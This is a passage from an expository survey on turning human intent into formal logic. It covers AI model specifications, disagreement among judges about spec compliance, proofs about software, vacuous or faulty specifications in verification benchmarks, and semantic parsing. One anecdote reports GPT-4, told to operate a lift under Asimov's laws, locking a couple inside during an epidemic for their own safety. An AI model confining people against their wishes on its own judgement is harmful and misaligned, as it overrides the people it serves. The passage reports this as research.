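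A system that uses logic can also decline to answer when its translation fails a check. In the results that Kordjamshidi and colleagues reproduce from *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, GPT-5 on its own calculated the tax correctly in 76 percent of cases and incorrectly in 24 percent. With the hand-written rules and the option to abstain, it was right in 50 percent of cases and wrong in 2 percent. A taxpayer might well prefer the second system if someone else can handle the 48 percent of cases where it abstains. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) describes language models as accurate enough for people to discuss deploying them in law, but with persistent gaps in their reasoning.

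### Constitutions and model specifications

AI companies have mostly written their models' rules of conduct in plain language. Anthropic has its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its GPT models. Both companies have recently explained how much they rely on rules and how much on a model's judgement.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) grants that specific rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable. It keeps some, called "hard constraints", for especially high-stakes behaviour that Claude should never engage in. But Anthropic thinks rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, or when a model follows them too rigidly, so most of the document gives priorities and the reasons for them. It compares Claude to an experienced professional trusted to use judgement instead of a checklist. The document describes itself as the final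 authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to that vision.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, on the grounds that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated "chain of command", which still determines whose instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI has also said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, which limits how far a model may act on its own view of what is good.

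Both documents supplement their values with more specific guidance. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar points out that Anthropic's constitution defines terms, ranks priorities and works through examples, which all help to interpret its broad principles. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples there are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several considerations already support the answer.

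KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In its own tests of earlier versions, OpenAI measured compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These percentages depend on a judge who can tell whether a response complies.

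### Disagreement about what a principle requires

Judges often disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that each put two reasonable values in conflict. In one, a user wanted a paragraph for a board meeting that guaranteed savings and mentioned no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

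The researchers then gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Any two judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of the responses. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. One judge found no falsehoods in it and passed it. Another ruled that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attributed most of the disagreements to different readings of the text rather than carelessness.

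Some requests also exposed conflicts within the Spec. If a question could come from a researcher or from someone dangerous, answering it may breach a safety principle, while refusing may breach the principle "assume best intentions". All five OpenAI models in the study failed the compliance check on 9.7 percent of the requests on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those on which they disagreed least. In standard deontic logic, two conflicting duties produce a contradiction that a program can detect. A language model gives an answer instead, which is more useful to the person asking, but the conflict can go unnoticed until someone compares many answers.

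The study looked for hard cases, so its rates of disagreement don't apply to everyday requests. OpenAI has also rewritten the Spec since then. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. It tested 56 principles from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, which was a list of short rules, by asking five open models whether responses complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

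Courts face the same problem and address it by methods such as following earlier decisions and applying agreed canons of interpretation. He et al. borrowed twelve of these approaches, including reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. Telling all five models to use the same approach usually reduced disagreement, though how much depended on the rule.

They also had a model reword five ambiguous principles. To measure ambiguity they asked one judge model to apply all twelve approaches and calculated the entropy of its verdicts,

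D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where P(y) is the share of approaches that lead to verdict y. D is 0 if all twelve agree, about 0.41 if they split eleven to one, and 1 if they split evenly. For "minimize overall threats to humanity", average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after rewording.

He and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can produce agreement without capturing what its writer wanted. One original principle required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version only forbids promoting or condoning them, and its entropy is about a tenth of the original's. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new version, but whether it opposes slavery is debatable. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that describes slavery neutrally would pass the new rule and fail the old one, so the new rule is too loose if the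 writer wanted active opposition.

### Predictable rules and unforeseen cases

Judgement is meant to handle cases that a rule's author didn't foresee, but it can also produce unexpected behaviour. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4, a model from 2023, was told to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When a couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. An explicit rule against confining passengers would have prevented this, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

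Whether a fixed rule or case-by-case judgement is better depends on how much harm each one's mistakes do. Suppose a robot looks after a baby for 10,000 naps, and during one of them a blanket covers the baby's face. If the robot follows a rule never to enter the nursery during naps, it fails once, in a way the parents could have predicted. If it judges each nap correctly 99.9 percent of the time, it makes about ten mistakes, most of which only wake the baby, and it very probably removes the blanket. Judgement is clearly better here. For requests to help build a chemical weapon, ten mistakes in 10,000 could be disastrous, and refusing a rare legitimate request does much less harm. This supports Anthropic's choice to keep hard constraints for a few high-stakes cases, although a model still has to recognise which requests they cover.

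The balance also depends on what happens after a mistake. He and colleagues point out that broad legal standards work partly because courts can review how officials apply them, and that AI training has no comparable safeguard. Logic makes some corrections easier. When Sergot's group found that their program mishandled cases of abandoned babies, they could find and replace the condition responsible. Developers who find that a model misapplies a principle can reword it and train the model again, but they then have to test whether its other behaviour has changed.

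## What does a correctness proof show about what the user wanted?

Computer programs are easier to describe in logic than households or statutes because their inputs and outputs are already symbols. Nobody has to decide what counts as a vehicle or where a nursery begins. If formal specifications capture intent well anywhere, they should do so for programs.

A correctness proof shows that a program does only what its specification allows. If the specification is not too loose, the proof guarantees behaviour the user would accept. A specification that is too strict does less harm to the user of a finished program, because a program that satisfies it may still be fine. Sometimes, though, no program can satisfy it.

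### seL4 and CompCert

One of the best-known proofs about software is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) reports that, as of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. Another landmark is CompCert, a compiler that translates C into machine code, whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

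The seL4 team had to write an abstract description of what the kernel should do before they could prove that the C code matched it. CompCert's main theorem is that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. Nearly everyone who uses a compiler wants this, and users supply the source program themselves, so CompCert's developers didn't have to guess what the program was for. The programmer still has to make sure that the source program does what they want. If they want 1, 3, 4 but write code that keeps one copy of each number, CompCert will compile that code correctly and the output will still be wrong.

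### Proving that a program won't crash

Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about another compiler, CertiRocq, which Claude Opus 4.6 produced in about 96 hours with little human help. Its author had spent several months writing a comparable proof by hand.

A much larger project followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which the company produced with a firm called Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes an input to the library. Claude proved a theorem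 about each of 239 entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property, which amounts to this:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A memory-safety error, which attackers can often exploit, occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. An assertion is a condition a programmer writes into the code that should be true whenever the program reaches it. More than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs fall below the limit, so fuzzing could never try them all.

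The theorems are about a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux's behaviour, in which each program runs in a single thread. The proofs were accepted by the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, the part that checks every step. They are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The work took a few weeks.

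Nobody had to ask the libraries' users what they wanted, because someone building a photo viewer and someone building a spam filter both want the library to keep running when given a malformed file. "Does not crash" is rarely too strict a requirement, although a program that should halt at once if it detects tampering is an exception. But the requirement is very loose, because an image library that returned a blank picture for every photo would satisfy it.

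Assertions can make the proved property stricter. If a fuzz test asserts that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, the proof covers that too. The project went further for zlib, a common compression format. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's implementation conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. A program that always returned a blank file would fail this specification. But engineers had agreed on that standard decades earlier, and most software has no such standard.

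Attempting the proofs led Claude to find and fix hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (a memory-safety error) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

### What a proof takes for granted

The theorems don't cover other ways of calling the same libraries. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) credits the project with shortening the list of things people have to trust. Because the proofs are about compiled programs, they don't rely on the compiler or on a mathematical model of each programming language. They do rely on models of the processor and of Linux, which somebody has to check against the real ones. The theorem also doesn't apply to a copy of the library compiled for a different processor, because that copy is a different program.

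Systems with proofs have failed for similar reasons before. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once. Some bugs crashed servers and others gave clients wrong results. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The researchers traced the bugs to mistaken assumptions about unverified parts, such as the code connecting the systems to the network and files, and to errors in the specifications and verification tools.

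More recent cases look similar. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports a Lean program as it runs. The proof did not cover the runtime. Gunton describes a project to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that runs a program and produces evidence that it ran correctly. The proofs established strong security properties for parts of the system, but people later found gaps beyond the limitations already known.

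The proof checker can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that Lean, up to version 4.33.1, had a bug that let it accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line statement that mathematicians have agreed on for centuries: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, already contained a formal version, and a program confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement. Most software, by contrast, has no agreed statement to compare with, so a person or, increasingly, a language model has to write a new specification.

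### Proofs of almost nothing

A program can pass a verifier even if its specification places no condition on the output. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens. They reproduced a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayajula had published in 2025, in which a model writes a program in the verification language Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a tool translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, they tried it on three collections of short programming problems and recorded three levels of success:

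1. The verifier accepts the program.
2. The program has at least one postcondition.
3. At least one postcondition uses a predicate, or named condition, from a separate specification file.

The table gives the results. The percentages for the second and third levels are shares of the programs that the verifier accepted.

| Level | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 99.1 | 97.2 | 92.2 |
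| Any postcondition | 5.3 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Postcondition uses a predicate from the specification | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

On HumanEval, 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, the verifier had proved basic facts, such as that the program always finishes, but nothing general about whether its answers are right. The example in the model's prompt probably encouraged this, because it contained test cases but no postcondition. Dafny assumes the results of such tests during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the habit of reporting only whether the verifier accepts a program, rather than the method they reproduced.

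They also warn against reading 1.9 percent as the share of meaningful proofs. A postcondition such as "the result is twice x" is meaningful but fails the third check if the model writes it directly instead of giving it a name in the specification file, while a named predicate that is always true passes. The 5.3 percent figure is an upper limit on the share of accepted programs with a meaningful postcondition, since the rest had none.

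Most of the programs worked anyway. On HumanEval, 92.6 percent passed the standard tests and 77.4 percent passed a tougher set. The model had evidently learned what such problems usually require, and the proofs contributed very little to that knowledge.

### Returning the maximum

*Verified but Vacuous* illustrates the faults with a request to return the largest number in a list. In one version, a model writes a good specification as a predicate called MaxCorrect, but the program's postcondition never mentions it, so the verifier accepts the program without checking it against MaxCorrect. In another, the postcondition mentions MaxCorrect, but the predicate requires only that the result be at least 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, a program that always returns 0 passes both the verifier and the check for a named predicate.

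The table adds some stronger postconditions to show what is needed to determine the answer uniquely. In it, m is the result, and the list is the same as before, so the right answer is 7.

| Postcondition | Examples of wrong results it admits |
|---|---|
| None | −2, 0, 3, 9 |
| m ≥ 0 | 0, 3, 9 |
| m is at least as large as every number in the list | 8, 9 |
| m is in the list | 3, 5 |
| m is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | None |

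The condition m ≥ 0 is also too strict, because it rejects the right answer when every number in the list is negative. Even the last condition needs a precondition that the list is not empty, because an empty list has no largest number and no result could satisfy the formula. The English request does not specify whether the program should then return 0, report an error or return nothing, and a user may well care which.

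Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't use a predicate from the specification and translates verified programs into the language Rust. On one collection of problems, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 percent) failed hidden tests. On another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) failed. The failures could have come from bad specifications, faults in the translation to Rust, or mistakes in the tests, and the researchers didn't work out how many each cause explains.

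Passing the tests didn't show that the specification was right, either. In the collection with 1,545 fully verified programs, 1,316 passed the hidden tests. The researchers compared the preconditions of these 1,316 with the benchmark's and tested whether their postconditions rejected wrong outputs. Only 535 (41 percent) passed this stricter check. So the model often wrote a correct program with a specification that didn't match the problem. Anyone who later used such a specification to check a new version of the program could miss a mistake that the first version didn't have.

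### Errors in the answer key

People make mistakes in specifications too, including the ones that researchers use to grade models. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, a person wrote a reference specification in Lean. A model must write its own specification from the English description and prove that it is equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that it satisfies the reference.

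Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications wrong and sent every finding to CLEVER's creators, who accepted all of them.

In 48 of the 80, the fault came from expressing the condition badly in Lean. The most common pattern, in 15 problems, was to write "P and Q" where the author needed "if P then Q". For the largest number in a list, the intended condition might be "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number". The faulty version would be "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number". No program that has to handle every list can satisfy the faulty version, because it is false for the empty list whatever the program returns. Another 12 had errors in operator precedence, which determines how Lean groups the parts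 of a formula. In 21, the author had misread the English description.

The auditors judged that models often did better than the references. The table shows the percentage of all 161 problems where each model produced a specification that counted as a valid reading of the English in at least one run, and the percentage where it proved a specification equivalent to the reference.

| Model | Valid reading | Equivalent to the reference |
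|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2 | 37.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0 | 28.6 |

The "valid" percentages are less reliable than the count of 80 errors. The agents judged the validity of their own specifications. The researchers inspected Claude's work, but CLEVER's creators reviewed only the findings about the benchmark. The models also had several attempts; in a single run with the simplest prompt, Claude's share was 91.3 percent and Kimi's was 75.2 percent. Still, these results are far better than the near-total lack of postconditions in *Verified but Vacuous*, probably because CLEVER asks explicitly for a specification, while the prompt in the other experiment gave an example without one.

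A proof did not reliably reveal that a reference was wrong. Across the 80 problems with bad references and one with a faulty supporting definition, Claude reported a fault in the reference 44 times while trying to prove a program correct. In 34 other cases it completed the proof against the faulty specification. This happened more often when the fault made the specification weaker, which makes the proof easier. A specification that is too strict tends to be noticed because the proof fails.

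In another 13 problems, the reference was sound, but the English also supported a different reading, which the models chose. These disagreements were most often about inputs at the boundary, such as an empty list. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading, up to four per problem, the number of matches rose only from 61 to 65 among the 80 problems with a sound reference. A model can therefore write a defensible specification that differs from the one the problem's author intended. Ordinary user requests don't come with a recorded answer to compare against, as CLEVER's problems do.

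In preliminary experiments for the same audit, the strongest agents also found errors in the specifications and programs of VERINA, another Lean benchmark. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes a different weakness in VERINA, which it calls specification leakage. In one problem, a program has to count the numbers in a list that are below a threshold. The specification contains an expression that does the counting, so a model can copy it into the program. The proof then shows little more than that the expression equals itself. If the expression counted the wrong thing, the program would have the same fault and the proof would still succeed.

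Their system solved 74 percent of VERINA's tasks, counting those where a model proved that the task was impossible, for example because no program could satisfy the specification. Such a proof is an achievement in logic and a helpful warning to the benchmark's creators, but it doesn't give the user a program.

### Are cheap proofs enough?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. His argument is mainly about cost. Developers have rarely used proofs because bugs usually cost less than the work of ruling them out, but language models make that work cheaper. He adds that it doesn't matter if a model writes an invalid proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. He would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than have people review it. He expects developers eventually to stop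 reading such code, much as they don't read a compiler's machine code.

He acknowledges that the hard part will then be defining the right specification, but points out that writing one is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. He also thinks models can translate between formal specifications and English at a manageable risk. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, says the new interest in proofs also arises because developers don't fully understand the programs that AI agents write for them, so they need some other assurance.

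Less than a year later, Keles agreed that the prediction had come true. He objects to the phrase "formally verified software" and wants people to state which properties they have verified instead. He argues that a proof needs no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the system and the prover all do. If any of them is wrong, a claim about every input may not hold. A bug found by testing is much easier for a person to confirm, because they can run the program on that input and watch it fail. But testing had missed the hundreds of bugs that Claude found in the OSS-Fuzz libraries.

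Keles and Kleppmann agree that specifications are the weak point, and differ mostly over how much that matters. Kleppmann is right that a specification takes less work than a proof used to. But a team that was going to spend 20 person-years on seL4 had good reason to get the specification right, and other researchers then examined the result and built on it. Even so, Keles points out, both seL4 and CompCert had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and no community of experts can read a thousand times as many specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, also find that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions.

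How much a proof shows about what the user wanted also depends on the kind of software. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say exactly what an engine should do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. One can prove that a calendar program never loses an appointment, but that proof doesn't show whether the user will find the layout clear.

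An older objection rejects the idea that a formal proof could be a source of confidence. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, generalising it and using it in their own work. Nobody does this for proofs about programs, because they are long and dull. The paper also argued that people's requirements are informal while programs are formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal.

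In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to AI. They mainly criticize OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, which they call "industrial pollution". They argue that human attention is limited and that large numbers of proofs nobody has understood will use it up.

The objection about reading is now much weaker for proofs about programs. No one needs to read 180 million lines of Rocq, because a program has checked them. Repairing a buffer overflow in an XML library helps its users whether or not anyone finds the proof enlightening. A bug in a checker is a real risk, but people can find and fix it once for everybody.

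The argument about the informal step is much stronger, because no checker can compare a formula with a wish that nobody has formalised. Specifications also need the kind of criticism that the 1979 paper described, and AI can supply some of it. People wrote CLEVER's reference specifications, and half of the problems had errors when the benchmark was published. Three AI agents found the errors, and the benchmark's creators agreed after reading the findings.

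## How well can everyday language be translated into logic?

People wrote CLEVER's reference specifications by translating English descriptions into Lean, and about half of the translations were wrong. Semantic parsing automates this kind of translation. With a reliable parser, people could say what they want in ordinary words and get a formula that a program can check.

### From hand-written grammars to language models

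In the early 1970s William Woods and colleagues built LUNAR, a program that answered geologists' questions about Moon rocks. They wrote its grammar and its rules of meaning by hand. Systems like this could work well on one subject, but adapting them to another meant rewriting many of the rules.

Later parsers learned from examples. In 1996 John Zelle and Raymond Mooney trained one on questions about US geography, each paired with a query in a language based on Prolog. Their collection grew into GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions that researchers used as a standard test for two decades. In 2005 a program by Luke Zettlemoyer and Michael Collins learned a grammar from such pairs. By 2016 researchers were training neural networks to write the query one symbol at a time without a grammar, as if translating into a foreign language. Language models can now write the query from a plain question and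 a description of the database.

A question in the style of GeoQuery is "What is the largest state that borders Texas?" Suppose the database has two tables. One, called state, gives each state's name, area and population, and the other, called border, lists pairs of neighbouring states. The question becomes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, in four steps:

1. "Texas" refers to the entry "Texas" in the border table.
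2. "State that borders Texas" picks out the states paired with that entry: New Mexico, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana.
3. "Largest" sorts these states by area, with the biggest first.
4. "What is" asks for the name at the top of the list.

```
SELECT state.name
FROM state JOIN border ON state.name = border.state
WHERE border.neighbour = 'Texas'
ORDER BY state.area DESC
LIMIT 1
```

The answer is New Mexico. If the parser sorts by population instead, the answer is Louisiana. Both queries have the same structure and run without an error, and the wording of the question doesn't determine which column to use.

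### New combinations of familiar words

In a compositional language, someone who knows the words and the rules can understand a sentence they have never seen. Neural parsers have no written rules, so researchers wanted to know whether these parsers could also interpret new sentences.

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could translate new combinations of familiar words into actions. They used SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands paired with actions. "Walk twice", for example, means WALK WALK. When they chose the test commands at random, their networks got more than 99 percent right. They then held out every command that combined "jump" with another word, but still trained the networks on "jump" alone and on commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". A person who knew these would have no trouble with "jump twice", but the best network got only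 about 1 percent of the held-out commands right. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 or more, the best network got about 21 percent right.

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, applies the same idea to English sentences and logical formulas. Some of its tests use a familiar word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and in the test as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Others use new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Networks scored 96 to 99 percent on sentences like those in training and 16 to 35 percent on the new combinations.

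Part of the gap came from ordinary training choices. In 2021 Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's score on COGS from 35 to 81 percent, mainly by not stopping training early and by scaling its word vectors differently. Other researchers reached nearly 100 percent on SCAN by building symbolic rules into the network. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues showed that a large language model could solve at least 99 percent of SCAN, including the long commands, with only 14 examples in its prompt. The examples showed the model how to break a command into parts and translate them in order. Andrew Drozdov and colleagues used a similar method to reach about 99 percent on COGS.

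These scores don't establish how well networks generalise, because a large language model's training text already contains "hedgehog" as an object many times. When Kim, Linzen and Paul Smolensky replaced such words with made-up ones in 2022, pretrained models did worse. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a stream of small tasks that each gave familiar words new meanings. It made almost no mistakes with new combinations of words in SCAN and COGS, but it failed on new sentence structures.

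SCAN and COGS leave out the hardest part of specifying a request, because they use sentences generated from a grammar, each with exactly one correct translation.

### Questions about real databases

The databases in text-to-SQL benchmarks come from real applications, so they are much messier. *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes BIRD, the most widely used of these benchmarks, which has more than 12,000 questions about 95 databases on subjects from hockey to healthcare. Many questions come with a hint about the database or the subject. BIRD scores a system by checking whether its query returns the same result as a reference query written by a person.

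In July 2024 the best system scored 72 percent. Gemini-SQL2 reached 80 percent in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, report that the leaderboard's best score was 82 percent by late August and that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 could score in the mid-80s. Data engineers and students scored 93 percent. Zhu and colleagues then used expert-checked examples to train a model that beat the human score.

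The Spider 2.0 benchmark uses business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and its queries can exceed 100 lines. In May 2026, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* listed a top score of 90 percent on the version called Snow. A 2024 agent using GPT-4o had scored 13 percent.

These percentages measure agreement with the reference queries, which are often wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 examples from BIRD and the 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public in August 2025. An AI agent flagged possible errors, and human experts decided which were real. They found errors in 263 of the BIRD examples (53 percent) and 76 of the Spider examples (63 percent). Spider's creators updated their reference queries that October, so the 63 percent figure may no longer hold.

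The table shows the kinds of error. An example can have more than one.

| What was wrong | BIRD, of 498 | Spider 2.0-Snow, of 121 |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the wording of the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query misuses the database | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator got a fact about the subject wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous or doesn't say what to return | 78 | 18 |

Most of these mistakes have little to do with what the question means. One Spider query had latitude and longitude in the wrong order, so it searched for weather in the wrong place. Several BIRD queries about schools also counted school districts. Experts who look at the database can agree on the correct query in such cases. Disagreement about meaning is limited to the last row, which covers about one question in six or seven. Some of the problems in that row are about format, since seven of the Spider questions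 didn't say that quotation marks had to be removed from the answer.

One example in BIRD has faults in both its question and its reference query. The question asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest time on the third lap. It doesn't say whether to return the driver's name or identification number, or whether it is about one year's race or all of them. The query sorted lap times as text, so a lap of 11 minutes would count as faster than one of 2 minutes. Jin and Zhu had to rewrite both. They also added an imaginary driver with an 11-minute lap to the database, because the faulty query happened to give the right answer on the existing data. This was one of the 48 examples they corrected in a random sample of 100 from BIRD. They changed the question in 19 of the 48.

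In a third BIRD example, it is hard to tell whether the question or the reference query is wrong. The question asks about pupils "from grades 1 through 12", and the annotator's hint says that this means K-12, which also includes kindergarten. Jin and Zhu count this as an error because K-12 has an established meaning. They are right about the wording, but if the person who wrote the question wanted the K-12 figure, the reference query matched their intent and the question misstated it. An audit cannot settle this from the text alone, and the question did not come from a real user who needed the answer.

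Errors in the references also change which system looks best. Jin and Zhu tested 16 systems on the sample of 100 examples before and after the corrections. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to joint first, largely because its correct queries had been marked wrong against the original references. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56 to 52 percent. In two of the examples where it lost credit, it had made the same mistake as the annotators, so part of a high score can come from repeating annotators' mistakes.

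Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*. They examined cases in BIRD and two other benchmarks where a system seemed to have failed, and found that more than two-thirds of these apparent failures came from flawed references.

### Matching atoms to objects

Translating an instruction into temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually", involves three jobs. The parser has to find the phrases that should become atoms, work out how the formula connects them, and match each atom to something in the system that will carry out the instruction. For "Eventually pick up the package from room A", these produce:

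1. "Eventually p₁", where p₁ is a placeholder for "pick up the package from room A";
2. F p₁;
3. F pick_up(package1, roomA).

The names in the last line come from the system's signature, a list of its possible actions and known objects. The formula F p₁ has the correct structure, but a robot can't act on it and a model checker can't test it.

*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) scored the structure and the complete formula separately, using instructions for traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. The structure is correct if the formula is logically equivalent to the reference when placeholders replace the atoms. For the complete formula to be correct, every atom must also name the right action and objects. The table compares Lang2LTL, a system from 2023, with the paper's own system, also called GinSign.

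| Setting | Lang2LTL, structure | Lang2LTL, complete | GinSign, structure | GinSign, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Search and rescue | 100 | 59.0 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Warehouse | 100 | 38.8 | 100 | 95.0 |

Another trained system, NL2TL, got the structure right 95 to 99 percent of the time, but it has no step for matching atoms to objects. Training seems to have mattered, since a system that only prompted GPT-4.1 scored about 42 percent.

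Lang2LTL did worst in the warehouse, although the traffic-light setting has twice as many objects to choose from. The warehouse was harder because Lang2LTL matches a phrase to the label whose vector is most similar, and people often describe the warehouse's objects in words that don't appear in the labels. For instance, "Bring the bookbag to shipping" might refer to objects labelled "backpack" and "loading_dock".

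Small errors also multiply, because a formula is correct only if all its atoms are. Lang2LTL's scores for individual atoms were 86, 78 and 62 percent in the three settings. If each sentence had two atoms and the errors were independent, it would get 74, 60 and 38 percent of sentences right, which almost exactly matches the actual results. With five atoms per sentence, even 90 percent accuracy on each atom would make only 59 percent of sentences correct.

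GinSign makes the matching easier by splitting it up. It first chooses the action, and the signature then determines what kinds of object the action needs. For "deliver", the system considers only items for the first slot and only locations for the second, so it can't produce a formula that delivers a location to an item. The candidates are part of the network's input, which lets it work with labels it never saw in training, though less well. When English and colleagues trained it on two settings and tested it on the third, its scores for objects fell from above 90 to between 61 and 73. They tested it on only one benchmark, where the list of objects never changes.

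The grounding here also stops at labels, so it can't correct a map on which an installer has swapped "nursery" and "kitchen".

### Why the scores range from 28 to 99 percent

Other tests of translation into logic have produced very different results. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, found that 93.7 percent of their system's formulas were well-formed, but only 27.8 percent were logically equivalent to the reference. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, by Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), a human expert checked 209 translations into the logic of "every" and "some" and judged 207 correct. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested translation into a logic for what groups of agents can bring about, and GPT-5.4 scored 86 percent when its prompt included examples.

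| Test | Who chose the atoms? | What counted as correct? | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | The dataset | Equivalent to a single reference formula | 27.8 |
| Aruta and colleagues | The model | Same meaning as the reference, according to a judge model | 85.6 |
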